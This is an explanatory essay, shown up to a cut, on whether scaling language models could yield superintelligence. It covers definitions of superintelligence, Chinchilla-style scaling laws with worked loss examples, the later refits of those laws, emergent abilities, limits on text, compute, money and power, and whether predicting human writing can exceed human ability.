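# Could scaling language models produce superintelligence?

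## What does the claim say?

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to carry out tasks. Developers have improved these models in recent years mostly by scaling, which means using more computation, data and practice with broadly the same method. Some researchers expect that continued scaling will eventually produce superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A bolder version of the claim is that such a system could make discoveries largely by thought. Having learned how the world behaves, it would run experiments in simulation and so solve problems that nobody has solved. Other researchers reply that scaling will not produce some ability that discovery requires, or that no amount of thinking can replace observation. Part of the dispute is over words, since "scaling"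 and "superintelligence" each have several common meanings.

### How developers make and use a language model

Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a page of 300 words is roughly 400 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and does arithmetic on those lists.

The arithmetic passes through many layers of simple units, and a number on each connection sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts these numbers, which are called parameters or weights. Most current models use the transformer design, in which the computation for each token can draw on whichever earlier tokens are relevant. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*,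 a 2026 article in the news publication Transformer.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use the phrase "the cat jumped on the" as an example: a good model gives "table" a fairly high probability and "of" almost none. To write a sentence, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit real text:

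$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6.

In pretraining, developers start with random parameters and run the model over an enormous body of mostly human-written text. After each batch, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer to each prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

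Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and lets the model practise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the simple form of it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. The solution receives a single grade, which the training algorithm applies to every step of the attempt, making attempts like the successful ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grade can come from a verifier, which can check an answer without knowing it in advance. Proof checkers and program tests are examples. Without such a check, developers often rely on human judgements.

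Developers then normally freeze the parameters, but a frozen model can still answer a question better by using more computation. This extra computation, called test-time compute, can go into many separate attempts or into a long written line of reasoning, called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that reasoned first checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on coffee.

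### Two definitions of superintelligence

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes a machine that excels at only one thing, such as a chess program. The definition doesn't specify which humans the intellect must outperform, how many of them, or how much time they would have.

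Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) answer those questions and set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every domain. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means surpassing 200,000 person-years of work within one year. The limits on time and tools matter because without them the experts could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, which would make the comparison meaningless.

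A system could therefore meet Bostrom's definition and fail Google DeepMind's. One that reasoned better than any living scientist in every field, but worked alone and at human speed, might still do worse than an entire discipline. Contests with top specialists give direct evidence on whether a system meets Bostrom's definition. Nobody can stage a contest against a whole research field limited to the tools of 2010, so any case for ASI in Google DeepMind's stricter sense has to be indirect.

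Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and do not claim that a sharp boundary marks superintelligence. They use as a guide a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed earlier. It averages performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. No algorithm can compute the measure exactly, and it contains no threshold, so where superintelligence begins is a matter of convention.

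### Three meanings of "scaling"

In its narrowest sense, scaling means larger pretraining runs, with more parameters, text and computation. Sutskever meant this kind of scaling when he told Patel that the field had gone through an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked it because it was a low-risk way to invest, since loss falls predictably as the runs grow.

In a wider sense, "scaling" covers the whole current recipe, including reinforcement learning and test-time compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun over the past year to use as much compute as general pretraining, and even more.

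In its widest sense, "scaling" also includes building larger systems around a model. Developers connect models to search engines, code interpreters and other tools, and the resulting system, an agent, can plan and act over many steps. If a laboratory carries out its instructions, an agent can also run physical experiments. And because software can be copied perfectly, one trained model can become millions of workers. Genewein and colleagues concede that extra copies would not make any single model more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI. They may well be right, but their argument assumes human-level systems, so it cannot show that scaling will produce them.

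People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether scaling produced a result, because they mean different things by "scaling". Suppose a company leaves its pretrained model as it is, uses a hundred times more computation on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and finds that the new system solves problems the old one couldn't. Genewein and colleagues count computation at test time as part of scaling, so by their definition scaling produced the improvement. Sutskever's usage is less settled. In his conversation with Patel, he first called the move to reinforcement learning "a different type of scaling" but then said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." One side could therefore report the company's result as a success for scaling, and the other as proof that research had replaced it.

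Even if people agreed on the vocabulary, they would still disagree about the machines themselves. Sutskever also doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he holds that present models generalise far worse than people do.

### How new is a new problem?

An unseen problem is one whose solution does not appear in the training data. Such problems vary widely in difficulty. The easiest are new instances of a known type, such as a question on this year's mechanics exam that has new numbers and a slightly different setup but can be solved with textbook methods.

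Solving an open problem in an established field is more demanding. Specialists agree on what the question means and what would count as an answer, but nobody has found one. The recent AI outputs that Genewein and colleagues mention include a proof from OpenAI of "blowup" in the forced Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, here under an outside force, and blowup means that a solution breaks down after a finite time.

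Finally, some problems need new concepts because people cannot state them properly with the ones they have. The article from Transformer gives numbers and entropy as examples of concepts that somebody had to invent.

Discussions of what AI can do often fail to distinguish these cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, most experts agree that AI systems can solve well-posed, exam-style problems at graduate level but cannot solve those that require "novel insight". That phrase covers both open problems and problems that need new concepts, yet some open problems can be solved by patiently combining known methods. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came later, counts against the experts' view on open problems but may not show whether AI can solve problems that need new concepts.

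In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a particular result is new, since outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with symbolic reasoning, reported that its platform had produced a surprising design for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet: a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. A journalist at Transformer and an editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model, and got something similar that looked passable to their untrained eyes. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so the platform may have reproduced a known design rather than invented one.

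### The simulation claim and the steps it needs

The usual argument for expecting a text predictor to simulate experiments starts from pretraining. Memorising passages does not help a model predict new text, so it has to find compact regularities, and a compact description of data often describes the process that produced them. Suppose the training text includes many records of how long dropped objects took to fall from different heights. A model could store the records one by one, but if it learned the rule $t=\sqrt{2h/g}$, where $t$ is the time of the fall, $h$ the height and $g$ the strength of gravity, it would also predict records it had never seen.

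Sutskever stated the general claim in a 2023 interview: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, who quote him, consider this claim tricky. Statistical theory links good prediction to simplicity in a technical sense, but researchers themselves add the inference that the simplest predictor must be something like a physical simulation.

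If the inference holds, a model that had learned the rule for falling objects could apply it to a case that nobody had recorded. For a fall of 7.3 metres on the Moon, where $g$ is about 1.62 metres per second squared, the rule gives 3.0 seconds. This is a simulated experiment, a trial run in a model of the world instead of in the world. It is also an internal simulation if the language model does it itself, in its activations or its written reasoning, without a separate physics program.

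The simulation claim extends this from falling stones to molecules, patients and economies. The model would set up a hypothetical situation, work out what follows and learn from the result. Within a single task, it could learn by keeping the result in its written reasoning to guide later steps. More lasting learning would require further training on the results. Genewein and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained itself to superhuman strength at chess and Go in this way. However, the rules gave AlphaZero a complete and exact description of each game, an advantage that no model of chemistry or medicine has.

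The full claim needs four steps to hold.

1. Scale continues. Developers must be able to go on increasing computation, data and practice, and the increases must go on producing better models.
2. Ability passes the human level. Lower loss has to turn into greater ability, and ability has to keep rising past that of the people who wrote the training text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a "weak" scaling hypothesis, that error falls as computation grows, from a "strong" one, that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute only the weak hypothesis as things stand, because advocates of the strong one do not specify which abilities will appear or when.
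3. Simulation is accurate. The model must get the right answer for situations outside its data, including the consequences of actions. Genewein and colleagues name the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as systems that may resist precise simulation, and there even a superintelligence would have to experiment at the world's own pace.
4. Simulation yields new knowledge. The Moon result was already implicit in the rule. Drawing out such implications can be valuable, as it was for AlphaZero, but if gravity on the Moon had followed some other law, the simulation would only have repeated the model's mistake.

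Some of these steps could be true without the others. If ability passes the human level but simulation proves poor, the result could still be a superintelligence, though it would have to run laboratory experiments and wait for the results. An accurate simulator could also exist well short of superintelligence. But the full claim needs every step, so someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full claim about a 40% chance.

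## How does performance grow with scale, and how far can scale go?

Confidence in scaling comes from measurements showing that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly and fairly predictably as developers add parameters, training text and computation. But the curve doesn't measure the abilities that would make a model superintelligent, or show whether enough text, money and electricity exist for ever larger training runs.

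### How researchers found the scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, training text and computation, so each doubling of one quantity multiplies the loss by a constant factor. For parameters, that factor was 0.95 when text and computation were plentiful. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered by comparison. The trends held across more than six orders of magnitude without visibly flattening, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trends would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

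A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Its loss had followed the predicted curve, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do this. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued from these results that intelligence may be nothing more than simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a sufficient scale. He thought OpenAI was betting on this, while DeepMind still expected to have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

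Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use extra computation mainly to make models larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found instead that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, over seven points higher than Gopher.

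Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups scheduled the size of parameter adjustments during training. Developers normally shrink these adjustments as a run nears its end, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, so they estimated the loss of short runs from measurements partway through long ones, before this final improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and also used larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters.

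### The loss formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of pretraining, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

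For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this run needs about $6ND = 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text need a hundred times the computation, and the loss becomes

$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

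The hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.12, about half of the 0.25 that scaling could remove. No amount of scaling can remove the other 1.69. The smaller model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric mean), the larger one about 16%, and an ideal predictor would give it 18%. Each further hundredfold increase in computation would roughly halve the remaining excess again, so the loss would keep falling toward 1.69 without reaching it.

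### How far the formula can be trusted

The constants DeepMind published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts, and found that the formula did not fit them well. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions worse. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

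The refitted constants predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the run with a hundred times the computation. The refit also raises the floor, $E$, to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original constants predict almost exactly that loss for the larger run, so under the refit, reaching it would take practically unlimited scale.

The practical advice held up better than the constants. The refit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the parameter counts behind the analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 when the fit was repeated with each possible version of the counts.

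Long-range forecasts are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every version of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest run. Reaching the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much computation on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one, depending on the data set. A developer who relies on a single fitted curve would not see this range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the full set of DeepMind's own runs well, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it mispredicts the larger ones, and the error grows with the gap in computation.

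A better formula may help. The one in *Skaling* (2026) lets the effects of model size and data interact. It roughly halved the error within the range of one large set of runs, but for the most distant runs in that set, its error was nearly as large as that of Hoffmann's formula.

The constants also depend on the training text. For Gopher's computing budget, Hoffmann's formula put the best model size at 40 billion parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text and got 70 billion. The general shape of the curve is well supported, but its constants are specific to a training recipe.

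### From loss to ability

These formulas predict a model's loss but not its abilities. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and better exam results, and the two usually go together. But a developer who knows that the next model's loss will be 1.81 cannot tell from the formula whether it will be able to prove theorems.

Gwern made the best-known argument that small reductions in loss can reflect large gains in ability. A model in training first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then some grammar. These easy patterns account for most of the early improvement. Later gains have to come from what the model still gets wrong, such as what happens to ice cream in a freezer or which character in a story has died. Such mistakes are rare, so correcting them barely changes the average loss. For example, any reader would notice if a model couldn't match a pronoun to a woman's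 name, but Gwern estimated that fixing this would reduce the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. If he is right, the drop from 1.94 to 1.81 could come from learning much of what people call reasoning.

He had his own doubts. He thought there might not be enough text in the world to teach a network the rare, difficult patterns, or that a network might keep learning facts and turns of phrase without ever learning those patterns. He did not know what larger models would learn, and as far as he could tell, nobody else did either.

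A sceptical LessWrong essay from the same period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that people would make wonderful things with larger models but predicted that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The Navier–Stokes proof alone makes that prediction look badly wrong. But the systems that have done such work were also trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned at length in writing, so their success does not show that lower loss would have been enough by itself.

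### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

A model's abilities would be much easier to forecast if they rose as smoothly as loss falls. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to jump instead. These abilities, which they called "emergent", were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score performance, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount.

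To see how this can happen, suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and a test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. If accuracy per digit rises to 80%, the model gets full credit on 11% of attempts. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Even if accuracy per digit improves steadily, a chart of correct answers will show almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT models. When they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a measure of how close each answer was, the sudden jumps in arithmetic disappeared. They also created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported them, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

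People often care about the harsh measure, since a bridge calculation with one wrong digit is wrong. An ability can therefore become useful suddenly even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. The objection still undermines the idea that such jumps are unpredictable in principle, because anyone who had tracked accuracy per digit could have seen this one coming. In practice, though, forecasters would need to know in advance which finer measure to track, and nobody has proposed one for an ability like inventing a scientific theory.

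Because abilities are hard to predict, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong scaling hypothesis, which concerns abilities, untestable as it stands. The weak hypothesis, which concerns only error, is testable, but they find it uninteresting by itself because people care about scaling laws only for what they imply about abilities. Making specific forecasts in advance would make the strong hypothesis testable. They also worry that researchers lack good theories of what their tests measure in a machine, since a question that requires reasoning from a person may not require it from a program.

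### Solving problems without learning

Ability can rise with scale without any learning. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) considers tasks that come with a verifier, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. A machine with unlimited time could write out every possible proof, shortest first, and submit each one to the checker. If a proof exists, the machine will eventually find it without knowing any mathematics. The paper proves more generally that, with unlimited computation, a system can reach the best possible performance on such tasks by brute force, "without any learning or insight".

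No real machine is in that position. If a proof is 200 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{940}$ candidates, and no physically possible computer could check more than a vanishing fraction of them. The other half of the theorem concerns systems that have to be quick. Achille and Soatto show that the most that training can speed up the search depends on how much information the training data share with the solution:

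$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h:D)$$

Here $h$ is the solution, $D$ is the training data, and $I(h:D)$ is the number of bits of information they share. Ten shared bits can make the search about a thousand times faster, and twenty bits about a million times. A system that finds long proofs within hours must therefore have learned a great deal.

Achille and Soatto conclude that charts of accuracy against model size can mislead. Two systems may both solve 90% of a set of problems, one with a few lines of reasoning and the other after a million failed attempts, and the chart would show them as equals. Success per unit of computation would be a better measure of intelligence. This is a fair criticism of how companies report results, but their theorem does not show that today's models work by brute force. It also covers only tasks with a verifier, which many open scientific questions lack.

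Genewein and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the history of search programs. Giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every domain of interest, even chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly, for instance by learning to judge which positions were promising and ignoring the rest.

### Present trends in ability

Because loss is such an indirect guide to ability, forecasters increasingly extrapolate ability directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many tests into one score. It uses models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so models that took different tests can be compared. According to two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150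 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since April 2024 it has grown by about 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before.

The index does not support the idea that progress has stalled. But its points have no meaning outside the scale, so nobody can say how many of them separate a good mathematician from a superintelligence. It also covers only abilities that have tests.

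METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive measure, the length of task a model can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model usually succeeds at the short tasks and fails at the long ones. METR fits a curve to these results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the full series since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a somewhat longer doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon.

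By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few are long enough to show where such a model begins to fail. Any precise figure of several days is therefore an extrapolation.

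If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. Such a system would have enormous economic value, but it would still fail half of the year-long tasks, and success at the other half would only mean that it could do what skilled people already can. METR measures the horizon in human working time, so the measure cannot cover problems that no person could ever solve.

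METR's and Epoch AI's trends answer part of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint, because a forecast that the horizon will double every four months is specific enough to be proved wrong. But neither trend isolates the effect of scale, because both plot ability against time. Over the same years, developers enlarged their pretraining runs, found better algorithms, expanded reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. How much each contributed matters much more to the claim that larger pretraining runs will be enough than to the wider claim that all these changes together will be.

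### The supply of text

Hoffmann's formula assumes that developers can always get more text. If parameters and text grow in equal proportion, the text required grows with the square root of computation. Computation for the largest training runs has risen about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, so the text required would double every year. In one of its 2022 projections, DeepMind estimated that training a model with one trillion parameters would take 26.5 trillion tokens, and that training one with ten trillion would take 292 trillion. The carefully filtered text collections that Genewein and colleagues mention contain up to about three trillion tokens.

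Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that high-quality text will run out later this decade. The size of the total stock is uncertain, but if demand doubles every year, even a stock four times larger than expected would last only two years longer.

Commercial pressure brings forward the date when developers run out of training text. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. A company with hundreds of millions of users may save money overall this way, even though a larger model could reach the same loss with less training computation.

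Hoffmann's formula also implies that running out of text would limit the gains from larger models. Suppose a developer has reached 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, the larger run in the worked example, and can find no more text. With the original constants, even an infinitely large model would only lower the loss from 1.81 to 1.78. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that returns diminish when either parameters or data stay fixed while the other grows.

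Scaling in the wider sense could continue despite a shortage of human text, because developers can also train models on images, sound, video and data that models generate. Genewein and colleagues think these sources may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly, but they also warn that training on model-generated text can make today's systems worse. The pretraining curve of 2020 to 2022 seems unlikely to continue on fresh human writing, because there isn't enough of it.

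### Computation, money, chips and power

Growth in computation is easier to forecast, because it has been steady for at least a decade. Genewein and colleagues break it down into three factors. Better hardware has raised the computation available per dollar by about 1.5 times a year. Spending on computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Multiplied together, these give the growth of what they call effective compute:

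$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold a year. The first two factors alone give 3.75-fold growth a year, close to the fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. The hundredfold increase in the worked example takes about three and a half years at the 3.75-fold rate and two years at the tenfold rate.

All three factors are uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. Genewein and colleagues regard hardware improvement as perhaps the least uncertain and do not say which is the most. Algorithmic progress seems the hardest to measure, since the estimates they cite range from threefold to sixfold a year. Taking the higher figure would double the total to 22.5. Spending seems the least likely to keep growing at its current rate, because nobody can multiply it by 2.5 every year for very long, whereas research can in principle go on producing better algorithms.

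Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, but if it grew 2.5 times a year it would reach $28 trillion in 2030, close to the annual output of the entire United States economy. Growth may already be below that historical rate. The $725 billion is 77% more than the four companies spent in 2025. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had 106% more revenue in its latest quarter than a year earlier, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026). Both increases are extraordinary for companies of this size, but growing 2.5 times a year would require an increase of 150%.

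Electricity supply also limits scaling. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). If the largest site's power needs grew at the same rate as spending, 2.5 times a year, they would reach about 92 gigawatts after five years. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, and developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they would still need new power stations and transmission lines on a scale that normally takes decades to build.

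Genewein and colleagues think the trends could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They consider it equally possible that the present approach will reach its natural limits by then. The thousandfold increase seems attainable if investors stay confident, because the largest companies can afford a few more years of fast growth. Ten years at the same pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, and it is hard to see who could pay for that.

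If spending stopped growing, scaling would slow but not stop. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, or by about 3.4 million over a decade. This assumes that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without the growth in spending. But researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so algorithmic progress might also slow if their supply of computers stopped growing.

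## Can a model that predicts human writing surpass the people who wrote it?

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what people wrote, but the model could still become more capable than those people. Some text is much harder to predict than it was to write, and a model could also combine what different authors knew.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Writers often record things they could not have worked out. Imagine a chemist who measures how fast a reaction runs at three temperatures and prints a table that gives each rate relative to the first:

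| Temperature (kelvin) | Relative rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00 |
| 310 | 2.00 |
| 320 | 3.83 |

The chemist only had to read an instrument, but a model that predicts the last entry has to get it from the rest of the page. If the model has learned only that a number from 1.00 to 9.99 belongs there, it can give each of the 900 candidates a probability of about 0.1%. Counting the entry as one token, that adds 6.8 to the sum in the loss. Chemists have a standard law for how rates rise with temperature:

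$$k = A e^{-E_a/RT}$$

Here $k$ is the rate, $T$ is the temperature, $R$ is a physical constant, and $A$ and $E_a$ depend on the reaction. A model that has learned this law can calculate from the first two rows that the third rate should be about 3.83. Allowing for measurement error, it might give the printed number a probability of 10%, which adds only 2.3 to its loss. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the law, although the chemist didn't need it to fill in the table.

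In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. In one example, a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply 43 by 47 to get 2,021, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 2,021 to predict the primes. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT models would fail to factor the products of large primes.

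He similarly argued that an actress who can predict exactly which mistakes a man will make can play him convincingly, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as he is.

Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty, since more intelligent people do it better too. Yudkowsky then endorsed a narrower reading, in which the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That reading is correct, but it is also true of chess and of calculating digits of pi, and we can't infer from it what any particular model will learn. The reward is also tiny for something as rare as the chemist's table.

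### Why a better model may only be a better portrait

The essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, whose title uses slang for runaway self-improvement, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same training task. Pretraining rewards text that resembles what the likely author would have written. An extremely capable model could therefore portray an average person better than any novelist or actor, but it would still write what an average person would write. Nobody has an IQ of 1,000, so the training text contains no examples of what such an author would write.

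There is reason to expect a model that gets its abilities by copying people to improve more slowly as it nears the level of the best of them. This weakens a popular argument for superintelligence, which holds that nothing is special about the human level, so a system that approaches it quickly will probably pass it quickly. The argument may still be right about a program that learns chess by winning and losing, and the expected slowdown doesn't apply to abilities that a model doesn't copy, such as spotting patterns in unfamiliar data.

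According to the essay, a model could surpass human authors in some ways. It could write in one go what a group of people took months to draft and edit. It could also extrapolate from the range of authors in its data, perhaps to one with an IQ of 240. It is easy to extrapolate that such an author would work faster, make fewer mistakes and know more words. It is much harder to guess which problems that author could solve that nobody in the training data could, or what a society of such authors would have taught one another.

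To go further, developers would have to have the simulated geniuses write a new internet and train the next model on it. The essay assumes that multiplying IQ by 2.4 requires at least 2.4 times the parameters and 2.4 times the text. Generating that text would then take at least $2.4^2 = 5.76$ times as much compute as generating today's internet with simulated people of average intelligence.

This arithmetic doesn't work for IQ, because IQ ranks people against one another, and a score of 240 does not mean 2.4 times the ability of someone with 100. The compute required may not be much of an obstacle. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so writing a new internet in a single draft would take about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues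 estimate, a 5.76-fold increase would take about nine months. A more serious difficulty, also raised in the essay, is that many of the new texts would be scientific papers, and somebody would have to do the experiments.

In a postscript, the essay exempts mathematics and perhaps programming from its argument. Automatic checks in those fields can provide feedback that better human authors cannot, so reinforcement learning offers a way for models to improve beyond what human data allows.

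### Ability that the output hides

Yudkowsky and the portrait essay can both be right, because he writes mainly about what a model has to compute, and the essay is mainly about what training makes it write. A strong model that sees the opening moves of a game between two beginners might compute the best move while predicting the next one. But if a beginner would probably miss that move, the correct prediction is a worse move.

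Predicting scientific papers can also differ from predicting nature. If journals rarely publish failed experiments, the best prediction of a published result is success, even for an experiment that would usually fail. Training therefore rewards accuracy about nature only to the extent that published results are accurate.

Developers could use such hidden ability only if they found a way to bring it out, for example with a different prompt or further training. The ability may also not exist. A model can predict that a pupil will forget to carry a digit by learning the pupil's faulty method, without learning the correct one. The training task doesn't settle the question either way. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are predictors in much the same sense, since they predict what their senses will report next.

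### Better chess than the training data

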